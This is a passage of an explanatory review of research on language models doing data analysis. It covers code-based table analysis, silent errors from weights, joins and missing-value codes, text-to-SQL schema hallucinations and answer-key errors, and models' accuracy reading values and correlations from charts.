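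The comparison overstates what code alone contributes. In the reasoning-only condition, the models had no access to the data and could answer only from what they had learned in training. Mathematica used this condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data. The result shows that a model needs the data, but not how much more accurate it is when it runs code than when it reads the same table directly. The scores with code are more informative, because even the best model got about one descriptive task in twelve wrong when a computer did all the arithmetic.

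*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models that had a Python tool. The researchers took 1,000-row tables from six public datasets, on subjects such as bike rentals and house prices, and planted a pattern in each copy. In one case, they altered the outcome column so that it rose with another column up to a certain value and then fell. The model had to name that other column and give the value at the peak to within 5%. Before the researchers used a table, a separate program sorted its rows into five equal groups and checked that the group with the highest average outcome contained the planted peak. Because the researchers had changed the data, a model could not answer just by remembering the original dataset.

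Each model answered two kinds of questions. The 76 data-quality questions were about what is wrong with a table, for example which column marks the corrupted rows or which label stands for a missing value. The 64 feature-contribution questions were about how the other columns affect the outcome.

| Model, with Python | All questions | Data quality | Feature contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
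| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0% | 85.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7% | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| All six | 64.6% | 83.8% | 41.9% |

Python ran the calculations the models specified, but choosing the right calculation was difficult because a column can look important by one measure and unimportant by another. The wording of the questions had a large effect for the same reason. The models scored 51.0% on feature-contribution questions written in data science terms, which often name the analysis to run, but 32.8% when the same questions described a business concern instead.

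The researchers then gave the models a second tool that supplied ready-made results, including column summaries, correlations and fitted curves for each column's effect on the outcome. Accuracy on feature-contribution questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, while accuracy on data-quality questions barely changed, from 83.8% to 84.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best with Python alone, gained only 6 percentage points on feature contribution. The ready-made results helped most where a model had not found the right analysis by itself.

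Finding a hidden pattern is much harder than adding up a column, so the 64.6% is not an estimate of how often a model with Python gets a total right. Jia and colleagues also counted partly correct answers as wrong.

### Programs that run on the wrong numbers

Exact arithmetic on survey data can still give the wrong answer. Most surveys reach some groups more easily than others, so each record carries a weight, roughly the number of people or households it represents. Suppose that each N household in the example represents 300 households, each S household 100 and each E household 50. The weighted mean income for 2024 is then 32,000 / 900, or about 35.6, instead of 47. The code `df["income_2024"].mean()` still returns 47 without an error, because nothing in the program requires the weights. Many of Mathematica's tasks depended on applying such weights correctly. Nigenda and colleagues add that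 unclear labels and weak documentation made all the models less accurate. This is a particular problem when the weights are in a column with a cryptic name.

Joining two tables can create duplicates that were in neither. Suppose a second table gives a price index for each region in 2023 and in 2024. A correct join uses both region and year. A program that matches on region alone pairs every household with the index for both years, so six rows become twelve. This doubles the household count and raises total income for 2024 from 282 to 564. The mean is still 47, so a user who checks only the mean won't notice the error.

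Emergence AI's *Comparing LLMs for Planning and Code Generation in Data Science Agents* reports this mistake in tests of older models. Two tables in the test data had to be joined on two columns, and models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI often used only one, even though the input explained what the columns meant. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini failed every question that needed this join. The Claude and DeepSeek models made the join correctly about half the time.

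Missing values cause a third kind of silent error. Survey files often store them as codes such as −1, which later steps are supposed to exclude. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied how well open-weight models prepare such files. They used Next Steps, a study that has followed people in England from age 14 to 32. Researchers had already turned the raw survey files into a clean dataset, which served as the answer key. Agents received the raw files with descriptions of the variables and wrote R code to produce the same 102 variables across 20 tasks.

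Each of the seven models that produced usable output created at least 95% of the variables, but many of the variables contained wrong values. Gemma 4 31B, the best model, created and correctly filled 85.9% of the variables, and Ministral 3 14B, the weakest, did so for 52.6%. The models had little trouble with definitions that are the same almost everywhere, such as body mass index. No model completed the housing tenure task in any attempt, because the tenure categories are specific to the survey.

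Missing values explain much of the remaining error. Of the variables that Gemma 4 31B created, 86.2% met the accuracy threshold. When the researchers left missing values out of the comparison, the share rose to 94.4%.

Nixon and colleagues then checked how the errors would affect research findings. They used each dataset to compare the incomes of different groups at age 32. Each coefficient below is the difference in average income between two groups, in pounds.

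| Comparison | Human-prepared data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54.2 | 54.2 | 165 |
| In paid work at 19 and others | −38.6 | −38.6 | 10.6 |
| Men and women | 46.1 | 46.1 | 38.0 |

The data from Gemma 4 31B reproduced the correct results exactly. In the data from Ministral 3 14B, a single recoding bug changed the coefficient for paid work at 19 from −£38.64 to £10.60. The program had given some people with missing incomes the code 1 instead of −1, so the analysis no longer treated their incomes as missing.

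The bug also changed what a researcher would conclude. The correct estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −64.2 to −12.2, which is evidence of a real difference between the groups. The wrong estimate's interval, from −14.8 to 36.0, includes zero, so a researcher would probably report no clear difference.

R gave no warning, and the variables looked normal. The researchers found the errors only by comparing the dataset with the answer key cell by cell, which no user with a new dataset can do. Human analysts make such mistakes too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it examined.

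The agents in the main test also had more help than most users give, because their instructions spelled out how to derive each variable. When the instructions named only the variables and their categories, no model got more than 63.1% of its variables right. Some of this drop came from reasonable choices that differed from the answer key, especially about how to code missing data.

### Tables that already contain errors

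SleuthBench's data-quality questions make clear that the model should look for a problem. A user who asks for an average gives no such hint and may not know that the table contains errors. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with RADAR-T, a set of ordinary questions about tables with planted errors. For example, the model must find the mean age gap between film couples in which the male actor is older, or count the board games that meet two limits on the number of players. The errors are missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats and entries that contradict each other.

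An error matters only if it can change the answer. The researchers call a cell critical when it meets both conditions:

critical cells = cells with an error ∩ cells that can affect the answer

A typing error in the satisfaction column of the example table is not critical to a question about income. When an error is critical, the model should correct the value if the rest of the table shows what it should be, and otherwise leave the row out. For example, if the last household's income for 2024 appears as "77,000" in a column that is in thousands, the other values make it clear that the figure should be 77. If the second household's income appears as −999, the true figure can't be worked out from the table, so the best available mean is that of the other five households, 50.2.

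#### Finding an error is easier than fixing it

Human reviewers went through 154 of the tables, found the critical cells and decided which values to correct and which rows to remove. Zhang and colleagues then gave Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini the same questions with three versions of each table:

- the original table, with no mention of errors
- the table with every critical cell marked as an error, and an instruction to correct the value if the table supports a correction or otherwise to exclude the row
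- the table with the reviewers' corrections and removals already made

When the models ran code, they scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on tables where the errors were only marked, a net gain of 60 to 91 correct answers out of 154. Marking the errors made little difference compared with the original table, and the change was too small to tell whether it helped or hurt. Repaired tables also helped when the models read them directly, but by less.

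The models failed to work out the right correction for each cell and apply it before computing the answer. Overlooking the errors doesn't fully explain the wrong answers, since the marks showed exactly where the errors were. Arithmetic doesn't fully explain them either, since the models could run Python and did far better once the table was clean. The repaired tables contain the reviewers' decisions, and the correct answers also come from clean data, so a model that drops a row it could have corrected will usually get a different result.

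#### Row order changes which errors a model finds

In a second experiment, the models only had to list the rows with critical errors. Zhang and colleagues took 60 of the reviewed tables and moved the faulty rows as a block from the top to the bottom, without changing any values. No question depended on row order, so the correct list stayed the same. A response counted as a success if it included every faulty row, even if it also listed other rows.

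For 59 of the tables, they also compared placing the faulty rows close together with spreading the same rows out, keeping their average position the same. The results below are for direct reading.

| Model | All errors found, faulty rows near the top | All errors found, faulty rows near the bottom | Loss when faulty rows are spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 16.2 points |
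| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 7.9 points |

All three models found more errors when these were near the end of the table, closer to where their answers began. Using Python reduced this effect but did not remove it. A model with a code tool still has to choose what to search for, and it has the whole table in its input as text.

The practical consequence is that a table sorted by date or name may hide errors that the same table would reveal in another order. The researchers used this in a procedure that they call GBDI:

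1. Software makes five copies of the table and shuffles the rows of each.
2. The model inspects each copy separately and lists possible errors.
3. The software merges the five lists and matches each entry to its original row.
4. The model checks every entry against the table and corrects the value, drops the row or leaves it alone.
5. It then runs code on the cleaned table to answer the question.

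On all 313 RADAR-T questions, GBDI raised the accuracy of the five models by 3.8 to 18.5 points compared with code alone. For four of the five, the gain was too large to be easily explained by chance. GBDI requires five extra inspections of the whole table for each question.

The instructions for the fourth step contributed a good part of the gain. For Qwen Plus, the researchers kept the lists of errors fixed and changed only the guidance on handling them. Detailed advice on recovering values, fixing formats and checking the code gave 6.4 points more than a general description of the allowed actions. Even when the merged list contained every critical row, Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.5-Air gave some wrong answers.

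## Where do wrong column names come from?

To write a program that averages a column, the model has to name that column. Most research on naming errors concerns text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A database usually has several tables, so the query must name the right table and column.

Suppose the example table is called `households`, and a second table, `prices`, has the columns region, year and price_index. Someone asks for the mean income in 2024.

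| Error | Column in the query | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The name does not exist | `households.income` | The query stops with an error |
| The column exists, but in another table | `prices.income_2024` | The query stops with an error |
| The column exists, but the user asked about a different one | `households.income_2023` | The query returns 45 |

Many researchers count `prices.income_2024` as a schema hallucination, like the invented `households.income`, because the `prices` table has no such column. The figure 45 is misattributed.

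Some researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Before Generation, Align it!* (2024), a study of hallucinations in text-to-SQL, applies the word to any query that contradicts the question, the schema or the rules of SQL. By that definition, a query that returns the right result can still contain a hallucination, such as a join to a table it doesn't need.

### Why models guess names

If the schema is not in a model's input, it predicts column names that would suit many databases. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write queries for an Oracle database of orders, customers and suppliers. Each column name in this database starts with an abbreviation of the table's name, so the date of an order is O_ORDERDATE. Models commonly write ORDERDATE or ORDER_DATE instead. GPT-4o-mini also invented whole tables,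 such as ORDERS_SUMMARY. These names are sensible, but Oracle accepts only exact matches to the names in the database.

A long schema can lead to guessing too. Databases in Spider 2.0-Snow, a text-to-SQL test, have 812 columns on average (Jin and Zhu, 2026, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*). Text-to-SQL software therefore often passes the model only the tables and columns that seem relevant, and if it drops one that the query needs, the model has to guess. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that a system called CHESS was dropping the columns that link tables, so the model joined tables on unrelated columns. In a database of trading cards, it matched the ID numbers of cards with the ID numbers of card sets, because both columns are called `id`.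 The developers of CHESS confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Even a complete schema isn't enough when several columns fit the question. Jin and Zhu give an example from BIRD, another widely used text-to-SQL test. One question asks about the "Doctor's diagnosis", but the database has a Diagnosis column in both its table of patients and its table of examinations. Neither the question nor its notes indicate which one to use.

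Errors may also return later in a conversation. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, broke 500 BIRD questions into series of simpler questions that build up to the original. They gave these questions and the schema to five older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Contradicting the schema was among the most common errors. When a model did this in an earlier step, it was more likely to do it again in the final query.

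The first error may not have caused the second, since a confusing database could cause both. But such repeats were generally more likely when the model could see its earlier questions and queries. Seeing this history did not improve overall accuracy, which averaged 37.6% with it and 38.3% without it.

### Loud and silent failures

Whether a wrong name causes an error message depends on the software and on what the program does with the name. In pandas, the Python library that provides `df`, reading a missing column stops the program. Writing to one does not, because pandas creates a new column when the name on the left of an equals sign doesn't exist yet. Suppose prices rose by 3% in 2024 and the user wants the mean income adjusted for inflation:

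`df["income2024"] = df["income_2024"] / 1.03`

`df["income_2024"].mean()`

The first line leaves out an underscore, so pandas puts the adjusted incomes in a new column. The second line averages the old column and returns 47 instead of 45.6. The mean for 2023 was 45, so income seems to have grown by $2,000 when the real increase was about $600.

SQLite, a database program used in many text-to-SQL tests, can hide a wrong name even when the query only reads data. SQL uses double quotes for names and single quotes for text. But as Shen and colleagues explain, SQLite can treat a quoted name that matches no column as text. Take a query that counts the households with an income above $50,000:

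`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM households WHERE "income" > 50`

The query should fail, because there is no income column. But if SQLite reads "income" as text, it compares that word with 50 in every row. SQLite treats any text as greater than any number, so the condition is always true and the count is 6 instead of 3, the correct count for 2024.

Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with nested queries. A model wrote an inner query that referred to `disp_id` in a table of bank clients, which has no such column. SQLite instead used the `disp_id` column of a table in the outer query, so a condition meant to select certain rows was true for all of them.

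A real but wrong column, such as income_2023 in a question about 2024, causes no error message in any of these programs.

### How common each error is

Shen and colleagues studied 4,602 queries that had been marked wrong, from four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The questions came from BIRD and from Spider, an older and easier test. They sorted the errors by hand into 27 types, which took about 840 hours, and set aside cases where the answer key was wrong or the question was ambiguous. Their published counts add up to 3,655 errors, and one query can contain several.

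| Kind of error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax: the query breaks the rules of SQL | 73 | 2.0% |
| Schema: a name does not lead to one valid column or table | 316 | 8.6% |
| Logic: the query is faulty whatever the data or question | 75 | 2.1% |
| Convention: the query conflicts with how the database stores its data | 485 | 13.3% |
| Semantic: the query does not fit the question | 1,129 | 30.9% |
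| Rare errors and queries too wrong to classify | 1,577 | 43.1% |

In one logic error, the query divided two whole numbers, and SQLite returned 1 instead of 1.416. A typical convention error is searching for "legal" in a column that contains "Legal".

Schema errors caused 81.2% of the failures to run. There were 316 of them, and 73 syntax errors. Only these two kinds of error stop a query from running, so the percentage leaves out all other kinds. Schema errors made up less than a tenth of all errors.

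Invented names were a small part of the problem. Of the 316 schema errors, only 67 involved a name that did not exist. In 176, the most common kind, the query looked for a real column in the wrong table. In 421 cases, the query returned the wrong columns, or the right information in the wrong form, and the study doesn't give separate counts for the two. In one of these, the question was whose post was the most popular, and the query returned the number of views instead of the person's name.

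Schema errors were also easier to reduce with a better model. When the system MAC-SQL ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, its schema errors fell from 79 to 15 on BIRD and from 23 to none on Spider. Its errors in choosing what to return fell much less on BIRD, from 115 to 84. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so these counts don't apply to current chatbots, but a newer model that rarely invents a column may still choose the wrong one.

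### Checking names against the schema

Software can check names before a query runs, because the database keeps a list of its own columns. Mishra and colleagues use such a check to calculate a hallucination index:

hallucination index = invalid column references / all column references

Each distinct reference counts once. This query looks up customers who have placed an order since the start of 1997:

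`SELECT C.C_NAME FROM ORDERS O JOIN CUSTOMER C ON O.O_CUSTKEY = C.C_CUSTKEY WHERE O.ORDERDATE >= DATE '1997-01-01'`

The query refers to four columns, and only `O.ORDERDATE` doesn't exist, so the index is 1 / 4 = 0.25. The software adds the missing prefix to make `O.O_ORDERDATE`, which lowers the index to 0. If it can't find such a simple correction, it sends the model a list of the invalid names and the table's actual columns.

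The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions. When the model received only the question, 488 of its queries (97.6%) failed to run, and 11 of the other 12 were correct. In a sample of 50 failures, 41 involved an invented name, seven a real column in the wrong table, and two a feature from a different kind of database. When the model also received a handwritten list of the tables and columns, 475 queries ran and 310 were correct. With the researchers' software, which selects the relevant part of the schema and then checks the names, 487 ran and 313 were correct. The name check and its corrections accounted for 37 of those 313.

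The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots fail today, because the model was small and is now more than two years old, and the researchers deliberately withheld information that a chatbot normally gets when a user uploads a file. With the full software, the same model's output failed to run only 2.6% of the time. The experiment does show that the missing schema caused most of the failures, since they disappeared when the schema was added to the input and the questions and model stayed the same. A newer model might do better even without the schema, because the database is a public benchmark, TPC-H, whose column names are published, but that would not help with a company's private tables.

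Even with the full software, 174 queries (34.8%) ran but returned the wrong result. Most of these had the wrong grouping, join or condition, which an index of column names can't detect. The software flagged these results as wrong and let the model try again, but this corrected none of the 174. The index also skips any column written without its table name, so a plain `income` would pass unchecked.

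### Telling the model what the columns mean

A schema rarely explains what its names mean. Companies often record this in a semantic layer, a set of definitions for their columns and measures with rules for using them. It might define "revenue" as excluding cancelled orders, or "region" as where the customer lives rather than where the store is. Some semantic layers are software that builds the queries itself, and others are documents that a model can read.

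*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested how a document of about 9,000 characters affected models' answers to questions about a sample retail database, which had 25 tables and sales from 2007 to 2009. Three models near the frontier in spring 2026 answered the same questions twice, once with only the full schema and once with the document added. Each model had one attempt and could not look at the data or revise its query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the results matched those of a reference query. The researchers dropped one of the 100 questions because its reference query needed too much memory.

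| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document helped all three models by 17 to 23 percentage points, far more than the differences between models. Without it, they often chose real tables and columns that didn't fit the question. For example, the inventory table records the stock of each product every day, and the models added up the stock from every day, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and found no sales, because the data ends in 2009. The queries ran without an error in both cases.

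The researchers work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, and the person who wrote the document already knew the dataset. The judge is one of the tested models, although it graded both conditions. A chatbot that can explore the data might find some of these conventions itself, such as the last date, so the document might help it less. Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, often on questions that needed a percentile, a correlation or another measure the document didn't define.

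For a single spreadsheet, a sentence such as "income means income_2024, in thousands of dollars" can serve the same purpose.

### Rewording the question

A user without a reference query can still test whether a model's answers are consistent. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, a detector based on this principle. Metamorphic testing checks a program by changing its input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), so a program that returns different values for them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct value.

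SQLHD works in two stages:

1. The model lists the tables and columns that the question needs. SQLHD changes the question or the schema in up to eight ways and compares the lists. Replacing "older than" with "younger than" should leave the columns the same, while replacing the schema should change them.
2. The model writes the query. SQLHD applies up to nine more changes and compares the results. Adding "Tell me" at the start should make no difference, while widening a range should not return fewer rows.

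In one example, a model was asked for the majors and ages of students who don't own a cat. When the question began with "Show me", the model's query returned 35 rows. Without those words, the model wrote a query that looked for a `pet_type` column in a table called `students`, and the query failed.

The researchers tested SQLHD on Spider and BIRD with GPT-3.5, GLM-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all older models. Its F1 score ranged from 69.4% to 82.8%. It caught 82% to 98% of the hallucinations, but 28% to 45% of the queries it flagged were false alarms. It needs about 12 model calls per question, or about half as many if it stops once the first few comparisons agree.

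Rewording a question will not reveal an error that the model repeats for every version, such as using income_2023 when the question is about 2024.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The scores on BIRD and Spider depend on reference queries that people wrote, and many of these are wrong. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to look for errors in two tests and had SQL experts review what it flagged. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD questions. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%), using the version from before those queries were updated in October 2025.

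In both tests, the most common cause was that the annotators misunderstood the data or the schema. Some made the same kind of mistake as the models. One question is about which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses the column "Enrollment (K-12)", which also includes kindergarten. A model that correctly excluded kindergarten could lose a point for it.

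Other audits found different rates. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random BIRD examples by hand and found errors in 68 (34%). Their software, which compares each reference query with queries from several models, estimated an error rate of 37% for BIRD's whole development set and 27% for the original Spider. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set. Earlier audits found rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because researchers define errors differently. Jin and Zhu, for instance, include questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

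BIRD's developers released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand.

These errors can change which system seems best. Jin and Zhu checked a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and tested 16 systems on both versions of the sample. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while two other systems fell nine places. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the top system on BIRD's full development set can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

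This problem affects Shen and colleagues' counts of wrong queries less, because they removed the faulty references they noticed. Of the 12,340 queries they evaluated, 993 had been marked wrong because of an error in the reference. They did not look for the opposite case, where a model makes the same mistake as the annotator and is marked correct. Jin and Zhu found two such cases for one system, SFT CodeS-15B, which had counted repeated entries just as the reference queries did.

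## Can models read values and correlations from a plot?

A table states its values, but many plots only show them through the position, length or colour of a mark, so a reader has to estimate the numbers. Suppose a scatter plot shows the example households, with income_2024 on the horizontal axis, satisfaction on the vertical axis and a different colour for each region. Someone asks for the region and income of the most satisfied household. Answering takes three steps:

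1. Find the right mark, which is the highest point on the plot.
2. Match its colour to the legend, which gives region E.
3. Follow the point down to the horizontal axis and estimate where it falls between the printed numbers.

If the income axis runs from $0 to $100,000 over 500 pixels, each $1,000 covers five pixels. A reader who misplaces the point by 10 pixels will report an income of $75,000 or $79,000 instead of $77,000. To judge the correlation, the reader has to notice that all six points lie close to a rising line, but doesn't need their exact values.

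A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

When a chart prints its values, a model can read the text and ignore the marks. *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) examined 1,250 questions from ChartQA, a widely used chart test, and found that the text in the image was enough to answer 81% of them. A high score on ChartQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read the marks. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (Hong, Seto and colleagues, 2025), whose main tests date from January 2024, also asked models to turn simple bar charts without printed values into tables. All five attempts contained errors. When a chart had printed values that disagreed with its bars, the models followed the printed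 values.

### Length, position, area and colour

EncQA is a set of 2,250 questions about synthetic charts. Most of the questions can't be answered from text printed on the charts. The charts show data in six ways, called encodings: position, length, area, shade, colour category and shape. The questions include reading a value, finding the largest one, and deciding whether two sets of values are correlated. A value counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true one. The results below are for models from 2024.

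| Encoding | Reading a value: GPT-4o | Reading a value: o1 | Reading a value: InternVL2-26B | Correlated or not: GPT-4o | Correlated or not: InternVL2-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a bar | 38% | 34% | 72% | 51% | 54% |
| Position of a point | 54% | 48% | 48% | 96% | 56% |
| Area of a circle or square | 20% | 14% | 10% | 75% | 58% |
| Shade of a colour | 16% | 16% | 0% | 70% | 56% |

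The models did worst with area and shade, where they had to compare a mark with a legend instead of an axis. The scores for bars are also weaker than they look, because the values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A model that always answered 50 would be within 5% about 38% of the time, and GPT-4o did no better than that on bars.

GPT-4o was much better at comparing marks than at measuring them. It found the largest or smallest value at least 93% of the time with every encoding. It also counted the marks of one shape correctly 96% of the time, but it was right only half the time when it had to list every shape with more or fewer marks than a given number.

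In EncQA's correlation questions, r was close to either 0.1 or 0.9, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did well on scatter plots, the usual chart for this purpose, but its accuracy fell to chance when bars showed the same kind of data. The three open models in the main results scored between 50% and 60% with every encoding. Most models did well only when the correlation was strong, as they would if they answered "yes" to almost everything. Only OpenAI's o1 handled both strengths consistently. EncQA doesn't test whether models can tell 0.5 from 0.7, which is far harder than telling 0.1 from 0.9.

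### Where the coordinates get lost

When a model misreads a plot, the error could come from the vision encoder, the language model or the connection between them. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause in three small open models: LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. The researchers drew 768 simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, all at whole-number coordinates. The models had to count the points, locate one, measure the distance between two, find the highest or lowest, and work out the mean position.

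InternVL3 answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, and the other two models about 55%. All three models counted a single point correctly, but none counted 16 correctly. LLaMA-3.2 listed the coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots but only 20% on crowded ones, while InternVL3's lists stayed almost perfect.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from a model's internal activity. Probes on the vision encoder recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy in all three models, so the encoder had captured them. Probes on the language model did worse, so some of this information became harder to recover after the encoder passed it on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

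To test the arithmetic separately, the researchers inserted the correct coordinates into the models' reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision but changed little for InternVL3, which could already list the points. The first two had more trouble finding the coordinates than calculating with them, though neither reached a perfect score even when given the coordinates.

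However, supplying the correct coordinates lowered accuracy on all four tasks about overall patterns. The researchers drew plots with 16 to 128 points and asked, for example, whether the correlation was above or below 0.5, or which of two clusters a point belonged to. The models had to read the coordinates as text, whereas a program could have computed the correlation from them exactly.

### What current models still misread

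Newer models read ordinary charts much better. *PlotPick* (2026) tested whether models could extract all the numbers from a chart, again with a 5% tolerance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged an F1 score of 93.9% on six common chart types, including bar charts, line charts and histograms, and 71.8% on 12 other types. Two of the six common types had their values printed on the chart.

By July 2026, the best score was 93% on CharXiv, a test on figures from scientific papers, and 86% on ChartMuseum, which uses charts from the web. People score 93% on ChartMuseum, according to its own site. Surge AI, a company that makes AI benchmarks, attributes many of the remaining errors on older tests to wrong answer keys. But Mercor, which wrote an extension to CharXiv, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original test and 82.7% on the extended one. The new questions may be harder, or some of the old ones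 may have been in the models' training data.

Specialised charts are more difficult. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 questions from professionals who use charts such as survival curves, contour maps and engineering diagrams at work. Experts set the acceptable range for each estimate. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, answered 45.0% of the questions correctly without tools. By late November, Surge AI's leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. These scores don't estimate accuracy on typical professional charts, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed.

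Garre and colleagues examined the wrong answers from July and found that models often chose the right curve but misjudged its position. On a growth chart, one model followed the correct line for a four-year-old girl of median height but read 101.5 cm, just outside the accepted range of 100 to 101 cm. In a flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. When models reasoned for longer, they often repeated a misreading instead of correcting it, much as Qwen3-8B kept recounting the same 19 rows of its cycling table.

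Printed numbers can also mislead a model when they are near the wrong mark. Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, tested this in November 2026 with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value. A point A lies inside two rings. If the inner ring is at 900 and the outer one at 890, the surface rises towards A. If the values are swapped, it falls. They printed both values, each on its own line, and changed only which one was closer to A. The model had to say whether A was higher or lower than most of its surroundings.

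| Model | Inner ring's value is nearer A | Outer ring's value is nearer A |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

GPT-6 Luna's 21% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have assigned the nearest value to the inner ring, which is the visual equivalent of misattributing a number. Most models still did worse when they had copied both values correctly, so misreading the digits doesn't explain most of the errors. Two of the researchers took a blind version of the test and gave the right answer 107 times out of 108.

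Scatter plots with printed group names caused the same problem in all seven open models tested for it. On the contour plots, enlarging the area around A helped the leading models. In the harder condition, GPT-6.1 Sol rose to 99%, Claude Fable 5.2 to 93% and Claude Opus 5.5 to 81%.

### Questions the chart can't answer

A model can also go wrong by answering a question that it should question or decline. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, tested this with 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked them. The questions fall into four groups, which the scatter plot of households can illustrate:

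- **Irrelevant:** "How many regions does France have?"
- **Missing content:** "What was the average income in 2022?"
- **False premise:** "Why does satisfaction fall as income rises?"
- **Answerable:** "Which region has the most satisfied household?"

GPT-4o checked each response for hallucinations, meaning claims that the chart doesn't support. The scores below are the percentages of responses without any.

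| Model | Irrelevant | Missing content | False premise | Answerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65% | 70% | 19% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 53% | 50% | 59% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 31% | 17% | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 16% | 9% | 80% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 12% | 2% | 67% | 22% |

GPT-5-mini did best on answerable questions but usually gave an unsupported answer to unanswerable ones. Questions with false premises were the hardest group for most models, and several small open models failed every one. GPT-5's overall score barely changed when it was set to reason for longer.

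The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 1,062 questions, 823 have no answer in the chart, so a model that declined every question would score about 77%, higher than any model in the test. People probably ask far fewer unanswerable questions, but they can easily include a false premise by accident, for example after misreading a chart. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply to current ones.

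### Blurred, covered and misleading charts

Charts often reach a chatbot as photographs, scans or compressed screenshots. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 100 charts, using multiple-choice questions in which the models had to pick the wrong statement about the chart. The researchers then damaged the images in various ways and repeated the questions.

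| Chart image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 76% | 88% |
| Heavy compression | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| Heavy random noise | 59% | 68% | 67% |
| Heavy motion blur | 49% | 45% | 77% |
| Badly out of focus | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Important parts covered | 60% | 65% | 76% |

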